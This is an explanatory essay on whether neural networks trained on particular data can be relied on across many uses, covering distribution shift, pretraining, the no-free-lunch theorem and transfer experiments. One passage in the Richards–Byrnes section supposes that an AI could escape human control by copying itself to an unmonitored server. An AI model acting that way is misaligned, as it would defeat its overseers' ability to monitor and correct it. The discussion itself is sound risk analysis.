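# Whether neural networks trained on particular data can be relied on across the many applications they are used in

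## What the question asks

An artificial neural network is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. For most of the technique's history, engineers built a separate network for each job, such as reading postcodes or flagging suspicious card payments. In recent years a handful of companies have trained very large networks on text, pictures and sound of nearly every kind, and their customers now use the same network for letters, computer code, homework and medical questions. Nobody listed all these uses beforehand. Can people rely on an ability so far from the data that produced it? And does one network with a thousand jobs fail in more ways, or more surprising ways, than a thousand networks with one job each?

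Many people already depend on the answers. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) reports that ChatGPT, the company's chatbot, had 1.2 billion weekly users in September. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use it for a broader range of tasks over time. Anthropic, which makes the rival Claude models, tracks their use across hundreds of occupations.

### How a network learns from its data

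A neural network consists of layers of small processing units, called neurons, joined by connections whose strengths are called weights. An image enters the first layer as a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each point. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by the weights of their connections, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed function to the total and passes the result on. The last layer gives the answer, such as a 0.8 probability that a chest X-ray shows pneumonia. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review by more than 100 independent experts, the early layers of an image network might detect edges and basic shapes, while deeper layers combine these into faces or objects.

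Training sets the weights. In a brand-new network they start out random, and the first answers are worthless. After each batch of examples the training program compares the network's answers with the right ones and computes a single number for how wrong they were, the loss. It then works out, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and moves the weight a little in the helpful direction:

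new weight = old weight − step size × (change in loss per unit change in the weight)

The program just repeats this many times, and no one writes in a rule about lungs.

What the network learns depends heavily on which patients' X-rays it was trained on. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a classifier on X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. They had 42,396 images from 12,904 patients and kept a fifth of the patients back for testing. The average patient was 63 years old, and 34.2% of the X-rays counted as showing pneumonia. A network's training distribution is the range of cases its training data come from, together with how often each kind of case occurs. Here it includes the patients' ages, the X-ray machines and the rate of pneumonia, whether or not anyone meant the network to learn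 from them.

At the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, the average patient was 47, and pneumonia appeared in 1.2% of the X-rays. A difference like this between the training distribution and the cases met in use is called a distribution shift. The classifier's score was the chance that it would rank a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without. Random guessing would score 0.5, and a perfect classifier would score 1. The classifier scored 0.802 on new patients from Mount Sinai and 0.717 on patients from the NIH. It scored 0.756 on X-rays from a third source, in Indiana, but that set had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the true drop could be zero or as large as the one at the NIH. A knee X-ray would differ even more from the training data. It would be out-of-distribution, meaning that the training distribution covers such cases very thinly or not at all.

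The home test could not have revealed the drop at the NIH, because the test patients came from the same hospital as the training patients. *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers*, a later paper on COVID-19 X-rays, points out that evaluators often run only this kind of test.

### How one network comes to serve many uses

The Mount Sinai classifier began with weights from earlier training on ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs. Training on X-rays then adjusted those weights. The first, broad stage is called pretraining, and further training on a smaller, more specific set of data is called fine-tuning. Zech and colleagues note that combining the two saves training time and can keep a network from fitting the quirks of its examples too closely. They cared only about pneumonia, but they also trained the classifier on eight other diagnoses, including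 hernia and emphysema, because they expected the extra tasks to improve the training as a whole. Transfer is the effect that training on one task has on performance at another, and it can be good or bad.

A language model is trained in the same way, but on a much larger scale. The hospital's staff might use one to draft letters to patients, repair the booking system's code and answer medical questions. Such a model is pretrained on billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, using tens of thousands of specialised chips or more. For text, pretraining consists mostly of predicting the next fragment of a passage. This produces a base model, which can continue almost any document but makes a poor assistant. Developers then fine-tune it on examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning, which scores the model's attempts and adjusts its weights according to the scores.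 The hospital could then train the model further on its own data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a general-purpose model that developers train further on a large body of radiological images.

Prompting is the easiest way to put a model to a new use, since the user only has to type an instruction, perhaps with a few examples. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026), an analysis of possible routes to catastrophe, distinguishes this from training, which changes a model's weights. A deployed language model can respond differently to different instructions while its weights stay the same, so a clerk who wants a letter and a programmer who wants a bug fixed are using exactly the same weights. If something carries over from one conversation to the next, surrounding software has usually stored it outside the model.

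### Three things called flexible

People call neural networks flexible and mean quite different things by it, which leads to a good deal of talking past one another.

People sometimes use "neural network" to mean the architecture, the plan of layers and connections before any training. Most leading models share one architecture, the transformer, which has brought large improvements in translation, image recognition and speech recognition. An untrained transformer can't do any of these tasks yet, but it could learn any of them.

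People who say neural networks work across many applications sometimes mean that the learning procedure does. Reinforcement learning with neural networks has worked in a wide range of settings. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about surprising AI systems, mentions Go, the video game StarCraft II, the navigation of high-altitude balloons and the control of plasma in fusion reactors. But each success came from a separate training effort with its own weights, so the network that controls plasma can't play Go.

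Sometimes they mean that one set of trained weights can be reused unchanged. The hospital's language model is flexible in this way, but the scan classifier isn't. Fine-tuning falls in between, because it starts from the old weights and changes them somewhat.

The worry about reuse concerns trained weights. If the hospital trained ten transformers from scratch for ten jobs, it would have ten narrow systems with the same architecture, and a bad batch of training data for one would not affect the other nine.

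### Four claims

The case against relying on a widely reused network rests on four claims:

1. A network's data fix what it can do.
2. People can still reuse the same network across many domains.
3. Reuse gives the network more ways to fail.
4. Reuse makes its failures harder to foresee.

Claim 1 is about trained weights. A transformer can learn anything from speech to chemistry, but that doesn't refute the claim, because the openness of the architecture is why the data matter so much. The claim's strength depends on what counts as data. AlphaGo Zero, a Go program from the company DeepMind, learned by playing against itself. In an interview that Dharna and colleagues reprint, David Silver of DeepMind recalls that over 40 days of training it found the corner openings that human players had refined over thousands of years, then dropped some of them for openings of its own. So a network can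 learn to do things that people haven't shown it. But AlphaGo Zero's games were still data, and all of them were games of Go. The claim holds if "data" covers all the experience a network trains on, wherever it came from. Even then, "fix" is a little strong, because the architecture and the learning procedure also favour some rules over others that fit the same data equally well, a built-in preference known as inductive bias.

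Claim 2 is about trained weights too, either untouched or lightly fine-tuned. It seems to contradict claim 1 and doesn't have to. The training data may have been broad enough to include the "new" job already, or something the network learned for one job may help it with another. Those are very different grounds for confidence. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that a task can be unfamiliar to the user, or absent from the stated aims of training, and still closely resemble material from pretraining. Suppose the language model answers a question about a common drug correctly because thousands of web pages discuss it. That tells the hospital very little about how the model will handle a drug that regulators approved last week. (Whether any learner could be good at everything is a separate dispute, and claim 2 doesn't need it to come out either way.)

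Claim 3 is about the number of failure modes in the same reused weights. A failure mode is a distinct way in which a system goes wrong, with its own cause. Sienicki and Sienicki write that wide reuse may expand both the benefits of an AI system and the reach of its failures. Reach is the number of places where a single flaw turns up. If the language model misreads dates, and this spoils letters, code and medical summaries, the hospital has one failure mode that affects three uses. Dharna and colleagues argue that the abilities of modern models can "supercharge" existing failure modes, which would make old failures worse without adding new ones. Both points may well be right, but claim 3 would still need its own evidence.

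Claim 4 concerns how many of the failures of those reused weights someone could have predicted. Prediction is probably difficult, because developers may not anticipate every application of a model, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which results on tests before release don't reliably predict usefulness or risk in the world. Even a model with a low error rate could fail in unexpected ways. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026), a paper on what current tests of AI miss, treats the unevenness of AI ability as a problem of the type of failure as well as of failure itself. In its example, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, sticks with a bad strategy in a chess endgame despite having feedback and tools available. This is harder to plan around than an ordinary loss, because a colleague would expect a competent adult to notice that the plan wasn't working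 and try something else.

### Many failures or surprising failures

Either claim 3 or claim 4 could be true without the other, though they sound alike. Suppose a system has *n* failure modes, and people fail to foresee a fraction *q* of them. The number of unforeseen failure modes is then *n* × *q*. Claim 3 is that reuse raises *n*, and claim 4 is that it raises *q*.

A hypothetical office printer has 40 ways to fail, and its manual lists an error code for each, so *n* is 40, *q* is zero, and no failure surprises anyone. A second hypothetical machine has only five ways to fail, but its makers missed two of them, so *q* is 0.4. The second machine surprises people even though it has an eighth as many failure modes.

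In real systems, too, a failure can be hard to foresee even when the model is used for only one task. The scan classifier had one narrow purpose, and a careful team tested it properly on held-back data, but its score of 0.802 at its home hospital did not predict its 0.717 at the NIH. Zech and colleagues worried that clinicians may therefore believe a system to be more accurate than it is where they work. Language models, by contrast, have widespread failures that are easy to foresee. They tend to do worse in languages that are scarce in their training data. There are a great many such languages, but anyone who knows the mix of languages in the data can predict the problem, whether it is counted as one failure mode or hundreds.

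Known and unforeseen failures need different remedies. A hospital can work through a long list of known failures, fixing some and warning staff about the rest. Unforeseen failures require better prediction, or safeguards that limit the damage when prediction fails.

### One general model against many narrow ones

A language model that writes letters, repairs code and answers medical questions will have more failure modes than a scan classifier because it does more. The useful comparison is between one general-purpose model and a set of narrow systems that do the same jobs. For the hospital, those would be a letter-writer, a code-repair tool and a medical question-answerer, each built and tested for its one task.

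In symbols, let *F*₁, *F*₂, …, *F*ₖ be the sets of failure modes of *k* narrow systems, and let *G* be the set of failure modes of the general-purpose model on the same *k* jobs. Claim 3 holds if

|*G*| > |*F*₁ ∪ *F*₂ ∪ … ∪ *F*ₖ|

where the bars stand for the number of members and the right-hand side pools the narrow systems' failure modes, counting any that they share only once. It isn't obvious which way this goes. Three separate teams can make three separate mistakes in handling dates, where the general model makes one. On the other hand, the general model can slip medical advice into an appointment letter, and a letter-writer that has never learned any medicine can't. Claim 4 compares shares instead of totals: what fraction of *G* would have come to light before release, and what fraction of the pooled failures of the narrow systems?

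Sources differ on where to draw the line between narrow and general. *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) measures narrowness by how much human work a system needs, so a system requiring a hundred interventions per deployment is narrower than one requiring ten. This is a sensible thing to measure, but it classes most foundation models, the large pretrained networks on which developers build other products, as narrow, along with systems built for a single task. In the plainer usage, a narrow system is one built and tested for one defined task, while a general-purpose model is a single trained network that people can apply to many tasks through instructions or light further training. Generality in this sense comes in degrees. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* even counts AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of biological molecules, as general-purpose, on the grounds that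 researchers can adapt models of its kind to a variety of tasks.

The comparison should also be between finished products, because people rarely use a model on its own. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models with a chat interface, web access and software that processes content. Such software might filter out the stray medical advice before the letter is sent. The comparison should include the checks in narrow products too.

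Someone on the ward will eventually ask the language model to turn a consent form into a rhyme for a frightened six-year-old. No narrow system does this, so the model can't be compared with one, only with a nurse who has time to do it. Testers are also least likely to have tried uses like this, because there is no complete list of things to test for a system with no fixed purpose.

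## Whether any learner can be general

Some researchers think mathematics has already ruled out a learner that is good at everything. They cite the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert published in 1996 and which people often summarize as "all learning algorithms are equivalent". The summary must be incomplete, because taken literally it would give no reason to expect a network to do even one job well, let alone a thousand.

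### The no-free-lunch theorem

For the purposes of the theorem, a learner is any fixed procedure that takes labelled examples and returns a rule for labelling every possible case. Training a neural network counts, and so does ignoring the examples and always answering "no". Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, state the theorem for yes/no labels and a finite number *m* of possible inputs. A learning situation is one way the world might produce inputs and attach labels to them. The learner *A* sees a random sample *S* of *n* labelled examples, with *n* smaller than *m*, and returns a rule, *A*(*S*). Let *L*(*A*(*S*)) be the chance that this rule is wrong about a new example from outside the sample. Then, for every learner *A*,

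E[*L*(*A*(*S*))] = 1/2

where E is the average over samples and over all learning situations, with every situation counting equally. Tossing a coin would do as well.

Suppose doctors on a ward record whether each patient has a fever, a cough and breathlessness, in order to predict pneumonia. These symptoms give eight possible kinds of patient. Assume each kind either always has pneumonia or never does. The training data cover five kinds, and among these, the kinds with pneumonia are exactly those with a fever. The three missing kinds are patients with only fever and cough, only fever and breathlessness, and only cough and breathlessness. Each of these kinds could have pneumonia or not, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 ways to fill in the missing answers.

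A sensible learner continues the pattern and guesses yes, yes, no. A perverse one reverses it and guesses no, no, yes.

| True labels of the three missing kinds | Correct guesses, continuing the pattern | Correct guesses, reversing the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| yes, yes, yes | 2 | 1 |
| yes, yes, no | 3 | 0 |
| yes, no, yes | 1 | 2 |
| yes, no, no | 2 | 1 |
| no, yes, yes | 1 | 2 |
| no, yes, no | 2 | 1 |
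| no, no, yes | 0 | 3 |
| no, no, no | 1 | 2 |
| Average | 1.5 | 1.5 |

Every other learner has the same average. Any guess about a missing kind is right in four of the eight completions, so three guesses give 12 correct answers across all eight.

### The assumption that does the work

The result depends on treating all eight completions as equally likely. Under that assumption, the ward can learn nothing about the other three kinds of patient from the five it knows. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024) give a more extreme example in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*. Someone who has seen one million 1s in a row, and who holds that all sequences are equally likely, must still give even odds that the next number is a 0. Rao and colleagues, early critics quoted by Sterkenburg and Grünwald, called this "a uniformly random universe, in which learning is impossible", and it is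 unsurprising that all learners perform equally well in it.

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, describes the equal weighting as a tool for proving things about other cases, not as a claim about the world. He argues that a learner does well to the extent that it is "aligned" with the problems it meets, and that nobody can establish this alignment by reasoning alone. Even if some labelings are more likely than others, a given learner might fail on the more likely ones.

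Wolpert illustrates this with cross-validation, a standard way to choose between learners. Engineers repeatedly hold back part of the data and keep the learner that does best on it. Anti-cross-validation follows the same procedure but keeps the learner that does worst. The two methods perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems. Wolpert concedes that it is difficult to construct problems on which anti-cross-validation does better, and hard to imagine a scientist who would prefer it.

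Sterkenburg and Grünwald think Wolpert puts the burden of proof in the wrong place. To claim that all learners are equivalent, he has to justify counting all situations equally, and they argue that he hasn't. They accept a weaker theorem that needs no averaging: for any learner that works from data alone, there is a situation in which it does badly while some other learner does well. In the ward, the learner that continues the fever pattern fails if the three missing kinds don't follow that pattern.

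This weaker version seems to be the one worth remembering. It means that every learner needs an inductive bias, a built-in preference among rules, and that every such bias is wrong for some problems. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) similarly argues that a learner can have a justification relative to a chosen set of candidate rules, but that the choice itself has no absolute justification. It remains an empirical question whether the problems people bring to neural networks have enough in common for one bias to suit most of them.

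### Compressible data and simple rules

Goldblum and colleagues argue that they do, and that the problems share a measurable kind of simplicity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a piece of data, written *K*, is the length of the shortest program, in some fixed programming language, that outputs the data. A one-line program can print a million 1s, but a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has no program much shorter than the record itself, because there are far fewer short programs than possible records. For a random string of *n* bits, the chance that *K* is at least *k* bits below *n* is at most 2^(1 − *k*), which for *k* = 20 is less than one in half a million.

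If all data sets were equally likely, almost none could be compressed. Real data are compressible. With an ordinary compression program, Goldblum and colleagues shrank a collection of Amazon reviews to 393.2 megabytes, while a randomly shuffled copy took 836.7. Labels can be compressed too, because a trained network that predicts them well lets one store them in fewer bits. On most of the data sets the researchers tried, the network and the compressed labels together took up less space than a plain list of the labels.

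The other half of their argument is that neural networks have a matching bias toward simplicity. They built number sequences from short formulas, such as (2 + *i*) × *i*, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on, and measured each sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest formula that produces it. GPT-3, an older OpenAI language model, gave exponentially lower probabilities to more complex sequences. The researchers also tested untrained copies of its predecessor, GPT-2, with random weights. These already produced simple, repetitive sequences far more often than expected by chance, so some of the bias exists before training and doesn't come from the orderly text in the training data.

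A bias towards simplicity is useful because simple rules come with a guarantee:

*R*(*h*) ≤ *R̂*(*h*) + √((*K* log 2 + log 1/δ) / 2*n*)

Here *h* is the rule the network has learned, *R̂*(*h*) is its error rate on the *n* training examples, and *R*(*h*) is its expected error rate on new cases from the same distribution. *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the rule, where every program must mark its own end, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. Logarithms are natural.

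For a rule of *K* = 1,000 bits learned from *n* = 50,000 examples, with δ = 0.05, *K* log 2 is about 693 and log 1/δ is about 3. Their sum, 696, divided by 2*n*, or 100,000, is 0.00696, and the square root of that is 0.083. With 95% confidence, the error on new cases is therefore at most about 8 percentage points above the error on the training examples. For a rule of 10,000 bits, the margin would be about 26 points, which is too loose to be much use.

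No one can compute *K* exactly in general, but any compressed version of a network gives an upper limit on it, which is all the formula requires. A network with a great many weights can therefore still have a useful guarantee, provided that its weights compress well. The formula also doesn't depend on what the data are about, so it works the same way for data on lungs and on late aeroplanes.

People also take the no-free-lunch theorem to mean that an expert must choose a suitable learner for each new problem. A close relative of the same bound is evidence against this. Goldblum and colleagues imagine picking the best of 100 million candidate models by their scores on 20,000 held-back cases. With more than 99% probability, the winner's error rate on those cases is less than 3.4 percentage points from its true error rate. This margin grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates,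 so adding many more would widen it only slightly.

Wolpert had answered this type of argument before Goldblum and colleagues made theirs. He writes that an earlier attempt to refute him with Kolmogorov complexity merely assumes that simple problems are more likely, then finds that learners that favor simple solutions do better. His objection is logically correct, and it also applies to the later paper. No one can prove that next year's data will be compressible, but Goldblum and colleagues measured whether today's data are, and for a hospital choosing software, that is a better guide than an average over all conceivable problems.

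### Image networks on tables of data

Goldblum and colleagues' oddest experiment tested how well a bias designed for one kind of data works on a very different kind. A convolutional network is designed for photographs. It looks for patterns among neighbouring pixels and treats a pattern the same way wherever it occurs in the picture. The researchers took tables of data on subjects such as advertising clicks and airline delays, and turned each row into a small image by giving each feature its own pixel. Whether two pixels are neighbours means nothing in such an image, so the architecture's main assumption is false.

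The researchers made the categories equally common, so that a network couldn't score well just by naming the most frequent one. The convolutional networks still did well. The maximum error rates under the guarantee were close to the actual error rates on test data, and the researchers conclude that the bias towards simple rules explains nearly all of the networks' success. This counts heavily against the idea that each subject needs its own learner, though it doesn't show that an image network is the best tool for a spreadsheet.

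But each table had its own training run, and the network trained on airline delays could not predict clicks. The experiment is therefore evidence about the learning procedure, not about whether trained weights can be reused.

The guarantee has the same limit, since it covers only new cases from the training distribution. If someone had worked it out for the pneumonia classifier at Mount Sinai, it would have covered new patients there but not patients at the NIH. Goldblum and colleagues distinguish between problems that a learner can't learn and out-of-distribution cases where a rule it has already learned fails. Their argument is about the former.

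They also admit that a problem can be simple in Kolmogorov's sense and still be hard for a network, because a short program may need to run for a very long time. A transformer does a limited amount of calculation for each input, so it can't carry out some short programs. The paper cites work in which transformers fail on simple recursive problems, where a procedure has to call itself. The useful bias is therefore towards rules that are both short and quick to apply.

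### The case that all intelligence is specialised

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, has argued the opposite for years. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, February 2026), he and three co-authors argue that artificial general intelligence is a poor goal for the field because not even humans have general intelligence. Evolution made people good at what their survival required, such as walking and planning. Magnus Carlsen may be the best human chess player in history, yet it is no longer very hard to write a program that beats him. Many animals are far better than humans at finding their way by echo. LeCun says people overlook all this because "we're general in all of the problems that we can imagine" (quoted in Fast Company, 2025).

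The paper's examples are fair, but its use of the no-free-lunch theorem is less so. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that the theorem rules out any definition of AGI that covers literally every computable task, because no single algorithm works best on every problem. That is right, at least for the weak version. But they also use the theorem to argue for specialists, which it can't support. When all problems count equally, a specialist does no better on average than any other learner. It has an advantage only if some problems matter more than others, and then the outcome depends on how much the more important problems have in common, which the theorem doesn't cover.

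The version they cite is also a different one, a 1997 theorem by Wolpert and William Macready. It concerns optimisation, the search for the best value of a function, rather than learning from examples. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint show that all search methods perform equally well on average over a set of equally likely functions exactly when the set is closed under permutation. For example, if the functions are maps that give the height of the ground at each point, a set containing a map of the Alps must also contain every map made by shuffling those heights among the points. Igel and Toussaint conclude that the classes of problem people meet in practice are unlikely to satisfy this condition.

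Goldfeder and colleagues' second argument is that a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. This is true if the tasks have nothing in common. But to take an invented example, suppose ten office tasks each take ten units of training, eight of which go on learning to read English. Ten separate systems would need 100 units, while one shared system would need 8 + 10 × 2 = 28. The researchers accept that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure, and can hurt when they compete for the same weights. Which effect is larger has to be measured for each task.

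Their best evidence is AlphaFold, which made great gains by concentrating on one problem, the structure of proteins. They doubt that an AI asked to fold both proteins and laundry could match a specialist at either. They allow an exception for a system that "internally recovers specialization", for instance by routing each request to a suitable part of the network. This exception is large, because a hospital that uses one model for letters and code doesn't much care whether different weights inside it handle the two. LeCun doesn't treat the present division as permanent either. In an interview published by the American Academy of Arts & Sciences, he says that the models that work well for proteins are "really specialized" and mentions a hope for more generic ones.

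### Measuring adaptability

The paper proposes Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence in place of AGI. A system would have this intelligence if it could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and could also adapt to useful tasks that humans can't do. Goldfeder and colleagues would measure progress by how fast a system acquires new skills. They point out that the list of possible skills is endless, so testing them one at a time would never finish.

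The idea is close to the AI researcher François Chollet's 2019 definition of intelligence. He defined it as how efficiently a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, after allowing for what was built into it, how much experience it needed and how far the tasks differ from that experience. On this view, a program that plays superb Go after millions of practice games has shown a lot of skill, but not necessarily much intelligence. Goldfeder and colleagues reject Chollet's view that humans should be the yardstick. They also think the word "general" should be dropped altogether, while Chollet still calls human intelligence general, though only "in a limited sense".

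Speed of learning is a good thing to measure, and it moves the argument away from what "general" means. But the paper leaves open which tasks count as useful, and a system could learn one set of tasks quickly and another slowly. Measuring speed also doesn't show whether a system is reliable, because a model might learn a new task from ten examples and then fail on the first case that doesn't resemble them.

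### General or universal

The paper followed a public quarrel between LeCun and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. In December 2025 LeCun said on a podcast that general intelligence doesn't exist, as The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence.

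Hassabis accepts part of the no-free-lunch argument. He says any practical, finite system must specialise to some degree around the distribution it is learning. He considers a system general if its architecture could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He compares brains and large AI models to Turing machines, idealised computers with unlimited memory that can carry out any step-by-step calculation. As for chess, he finds it more remarkable that people whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering invented the game at all.

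Goldfeder and colleagues reply that they aren't confusing universal intelligence with general intelligence, because they think humans have neither. Universal intelligence would mean acting well in every computable environment. General intelligence, as Hassabis uses the term, would mean being able to adapt to any computable task. They argue that even if brains are roughly Turing machines, which they don't consider obvious, people have limited memory, time and attention, and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

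Neither argument fully supports its side's conclusion. Even an old laptop is a Turing machine if somebody keeps adding memory, so we can't infer from this what a system will learn from a given set of data. The "tiny sliver" argument is weak because almost all possible functions are incompressible noise, by the counting argument above, and a learner loses nothing useful by failing to learn them. Chess and echolocation support LeCun's case much better, because they are orderly, useful tasks that humans are bad at.

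The two men disagree less than their tone suggests. Both accept that finite systems have to specialise somewhat and that humans can still learn a remarkable range of things. In January 2026, both told audiences at Davos that the language models of the day were not a path to human-level intelligence (Fortune, 2026). Much of their remaining disagreement is about the meaning of "general". Hassabis uses the word to describe what an architecture could learn with unlimited time and data, which isn't much help to someone deciding whether to trust an already trained model with a new job.

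### Specialisation as a limit on risk

Blake Richards, a neuroscientist and AI researcher at McGill University, shares LeCun's view. In a 2022 interview on Michaël Trazzi's podcast *The Inside View*, he too began from the no-free-lunch theorem, but he noted that it concerns all possible tasks, including bizarre ones that nobody needs. For the tasks people care about, he said, there is no proof, only his intuition that a system could be good at a remarkably wide range of things and still not cover everything. He expected separate systems for science, robotics and conversation.

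From this Richards argued that AI is unlikely to run out of control. Some people fear that an AI good at programming will write a better AI, which will write a better one still, until the result outclasses humans at everything. Richards objected that an AI good at code would produce another AI good at code. He thought an AI would need to be good at manipulating people to escape their control, and that being good at code wouldn't give it that skill.

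He supported this with Gato, a single network that DeepMind trained on tasks from many domains. As he read the published results, Gato learned a new task better after training on data from the same domain than after training on data from all domains together. His reading may be accurate, but it is close to a truism, since more relevant data usually helps more when the amount of data is fixed. A developer can also add broad data to relevant data, and experiments on transfer can measure how much that helps. The Gato result concerns only one network, from 2022.

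Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, replied that Richards was picturing the wrong kind of system, one with a fixed set of skills, such as a better AlphaFold. Byrnes had in mind a system that, if asked to fold proteins and unable to, would download AlphaFold or read the literature and invent it. Although folding proteins and directing traffic are very different tasks, building a system for either one involves reading papers, running experiments and noticing when a plan has failed. Byrnes doesn't know whether the mathematician John von Neumann could have built either system given 30 years, the relevant literature and plenty of computing power, but the idea hardly seems outlandish to him.

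Richards had raised a similar possibility. A society with specialists in art and in science is good at both as a whole, and he wondered whether a collection of AI systems like that would deserve the name AGI. Byrnes says it would. He uses "general" to mean "not specific", as when someone says Boston generally has nice weather without meaning every day.

Byrnes is right on the narrow point that programming is a strange example of a self-contained skill, because people build most other AI systems by writing programs. An AI also wouldn't need to charm anyone to cause harm if it could copy itself to an unmonitored server. Richards's forecast of separate systems has turned out to be partly wrong, since customers now use the same network for conversation and for code. But the von Neumann example is a thought experiment. It shows that no theorem rules out such a system, but not whether training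 will produce one or how dependable it would be. If the hospital's model fetched a tool for each unfamiliar job, the staff would have to trust both the tool and the model's choice of it.

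## How a trained network carries over to a new task

Theorems about learning don't establish whether weights trained for one task will work for another, so researchers have had to measure it. An early clue was that the first layer of an image network learns edge detectors almost regardless of which photographs the network trains on. The last layer has to be more specific to its task, because each of its outputs stands for one category, such as "Siamese cat". The features must therefore change from general to specific somewhere in between.

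### General and specific layers

To find where a network's features stop being general, Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, transplanted layers from one network to another. They randomly split the 1,000 categories of ImageNet into two halves, A and B, with about 645,000 photographs in each half, and trained an eight-layer network on each. Then they copied the first few layers of network A, kept them fixed, added layers with random weights on top and trained the added layers on B. An ordinary network trained on B classified 62.5% of photographs correctly. If the hybrid network matched this accuracy, the copied features were general, at least for B.

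A hybrid might also do badly merely because copied layers were joined to other layers. To control for this, the researchers made hybrids whose copied layers came from network B, so the task never changed.

The first two layers transferred almost perfectly. Performance dropped slightly at the third layer and fell further from the fourth to the seventh. But in the third, fourth and fifth layers, most of the loss also appeared in the control, because neurons in neighbouring layers had adjusted to each other during training and new layers on top couldn't relearn that arrangement. Specialisation was the main cause only in layers six and seven.

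When the researchers let all the layers keep learning, the loss in performance disappeared. These fine-tuned hybrids beat networks trained on B alone by 1.6% on average, and by 2.1% when at least five layers came from A. Controls trained for just as long did not show this improvement, so the benefit came from the first set of photographs.

Engineers usually reuse a trained network by keeping the early layers, replacing the last one and letting the new data adjust the rest. This worked well enough for the pneumonia classifier at Mount Sinai, which started from ImageNet weights, presumably because the early layers detect edges, which X-rays also contain. But how well features transfer always depends on both the original task and the new one. When Yosinski and colleagues separated man-made objects from natural ones, features transferred less well between the two groups, though they still worked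 better than random weights.

### How much data pretraining replaces

A head start like this can be measured in data. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, trained transformers of many sizes to predict code in the programming language Python. Some models started from scratch and others had first trained on English text. For each pretrained model, the researchers worked out how much extra Python a model of the same size would have needed to do equally well from scratch. When Python was scarce, a simple formula fitted the results:

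D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

D_T is the effective data transferred, the amount of extra Python that would have helped as much as pretraining did. D_F is the amount of Python used in fine-tuning. Both are measured in characters. N is the number of weights in the model, excluding those that encode its vocabulary and the positions of words. The exponents α and β set how fast the benefit grows with fine-tuning data and with model size, and k sets the overall scale. For the step from English to Python, k was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38.

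For a model with 40 million weights and 300,000 characters of Python, D_F^α is about 9.7 and N^β about 774, so D_T is 19,000 × 9.7 × 774, or roughly 140 million characters. That is about 470 times the amount of Python the model was trained on. The researchers' measured curve gives a ratio nearer 1,000, so the formula is off by about a factor of two here.

Using ten times as much fine-tuning data multiplies D_T by only 10^0.18, about 1.5, while using a model ten times larger multiplies it by 10^0.38, about 2.4. D_T also depends on the pretraining data. When half the pretraining text was code in languages other than Python, k rose to 210,000 and α fell to 0.096, which makes D_T nearly four times as large in the example above. Hernandez and colleagues interpret a smaller α as a sign that the pretraining and fine-tuning data are closer to each other.

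The formula also suggests roughly why prompting works. The researchers extrapolated it to a model the size of GPT-3 with a single character of fine-tuning, which is practically none. They estimated that pretraining on text alone was equivalent to 370 million characters of Python. They call this estimate speculative, but it fits what users see. A prompt can supply facts and examples, but it mostly selects among abilities the model already gained in training.

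Pretraining can also hurt performance, which researchers call negative transfer. The smallest models, with a million weights, did better when trained from scratch once they had more than 100 million characters of Python. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, because the pretrained weights seemed to be stuck in a state that further training could not undo. The researchers didn't try hard to fix the problem through tuning, and larger models may not have it.

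All this comes from one pair of data sets. A later paper, *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024), uses a different formula, in which the loss after fine-tuning is

(G + A × p^−α) × f^−β + E

Here p is the amount of pretraining, f is the amount of fine-tuning data, and the other letters are fitted constants, with new values for α and β. As p grows, the term with A shrinks toward zero, but G stays. If this form is right and G is above zero, no amount of general pretraining can completely replace examples of the new task.

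### Training on answers a program can check

Most of the recent evidence on transfer comes from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The model writes, say, 16 solutions to a maths problem, and a program compares each final answer with the correct one. Training then makes the solutions with correct answers more likely and the others less likely. Supervised fine-tuning instead trains the model to imitate solutions written by a person or another model.

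In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two models, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT, with reinforcement learning on the same 48,000 maths problems. Qwen improved on all four maths tests and Gemma on three. On 8 of the 14 tests outside maths, however, one model's score rose and the other's fell. The table gives some of the scores, in per cent.

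| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths (MATH500) | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Chemistry (Science) | 42.2 | 46.4 | 36.7 | 32.5 |
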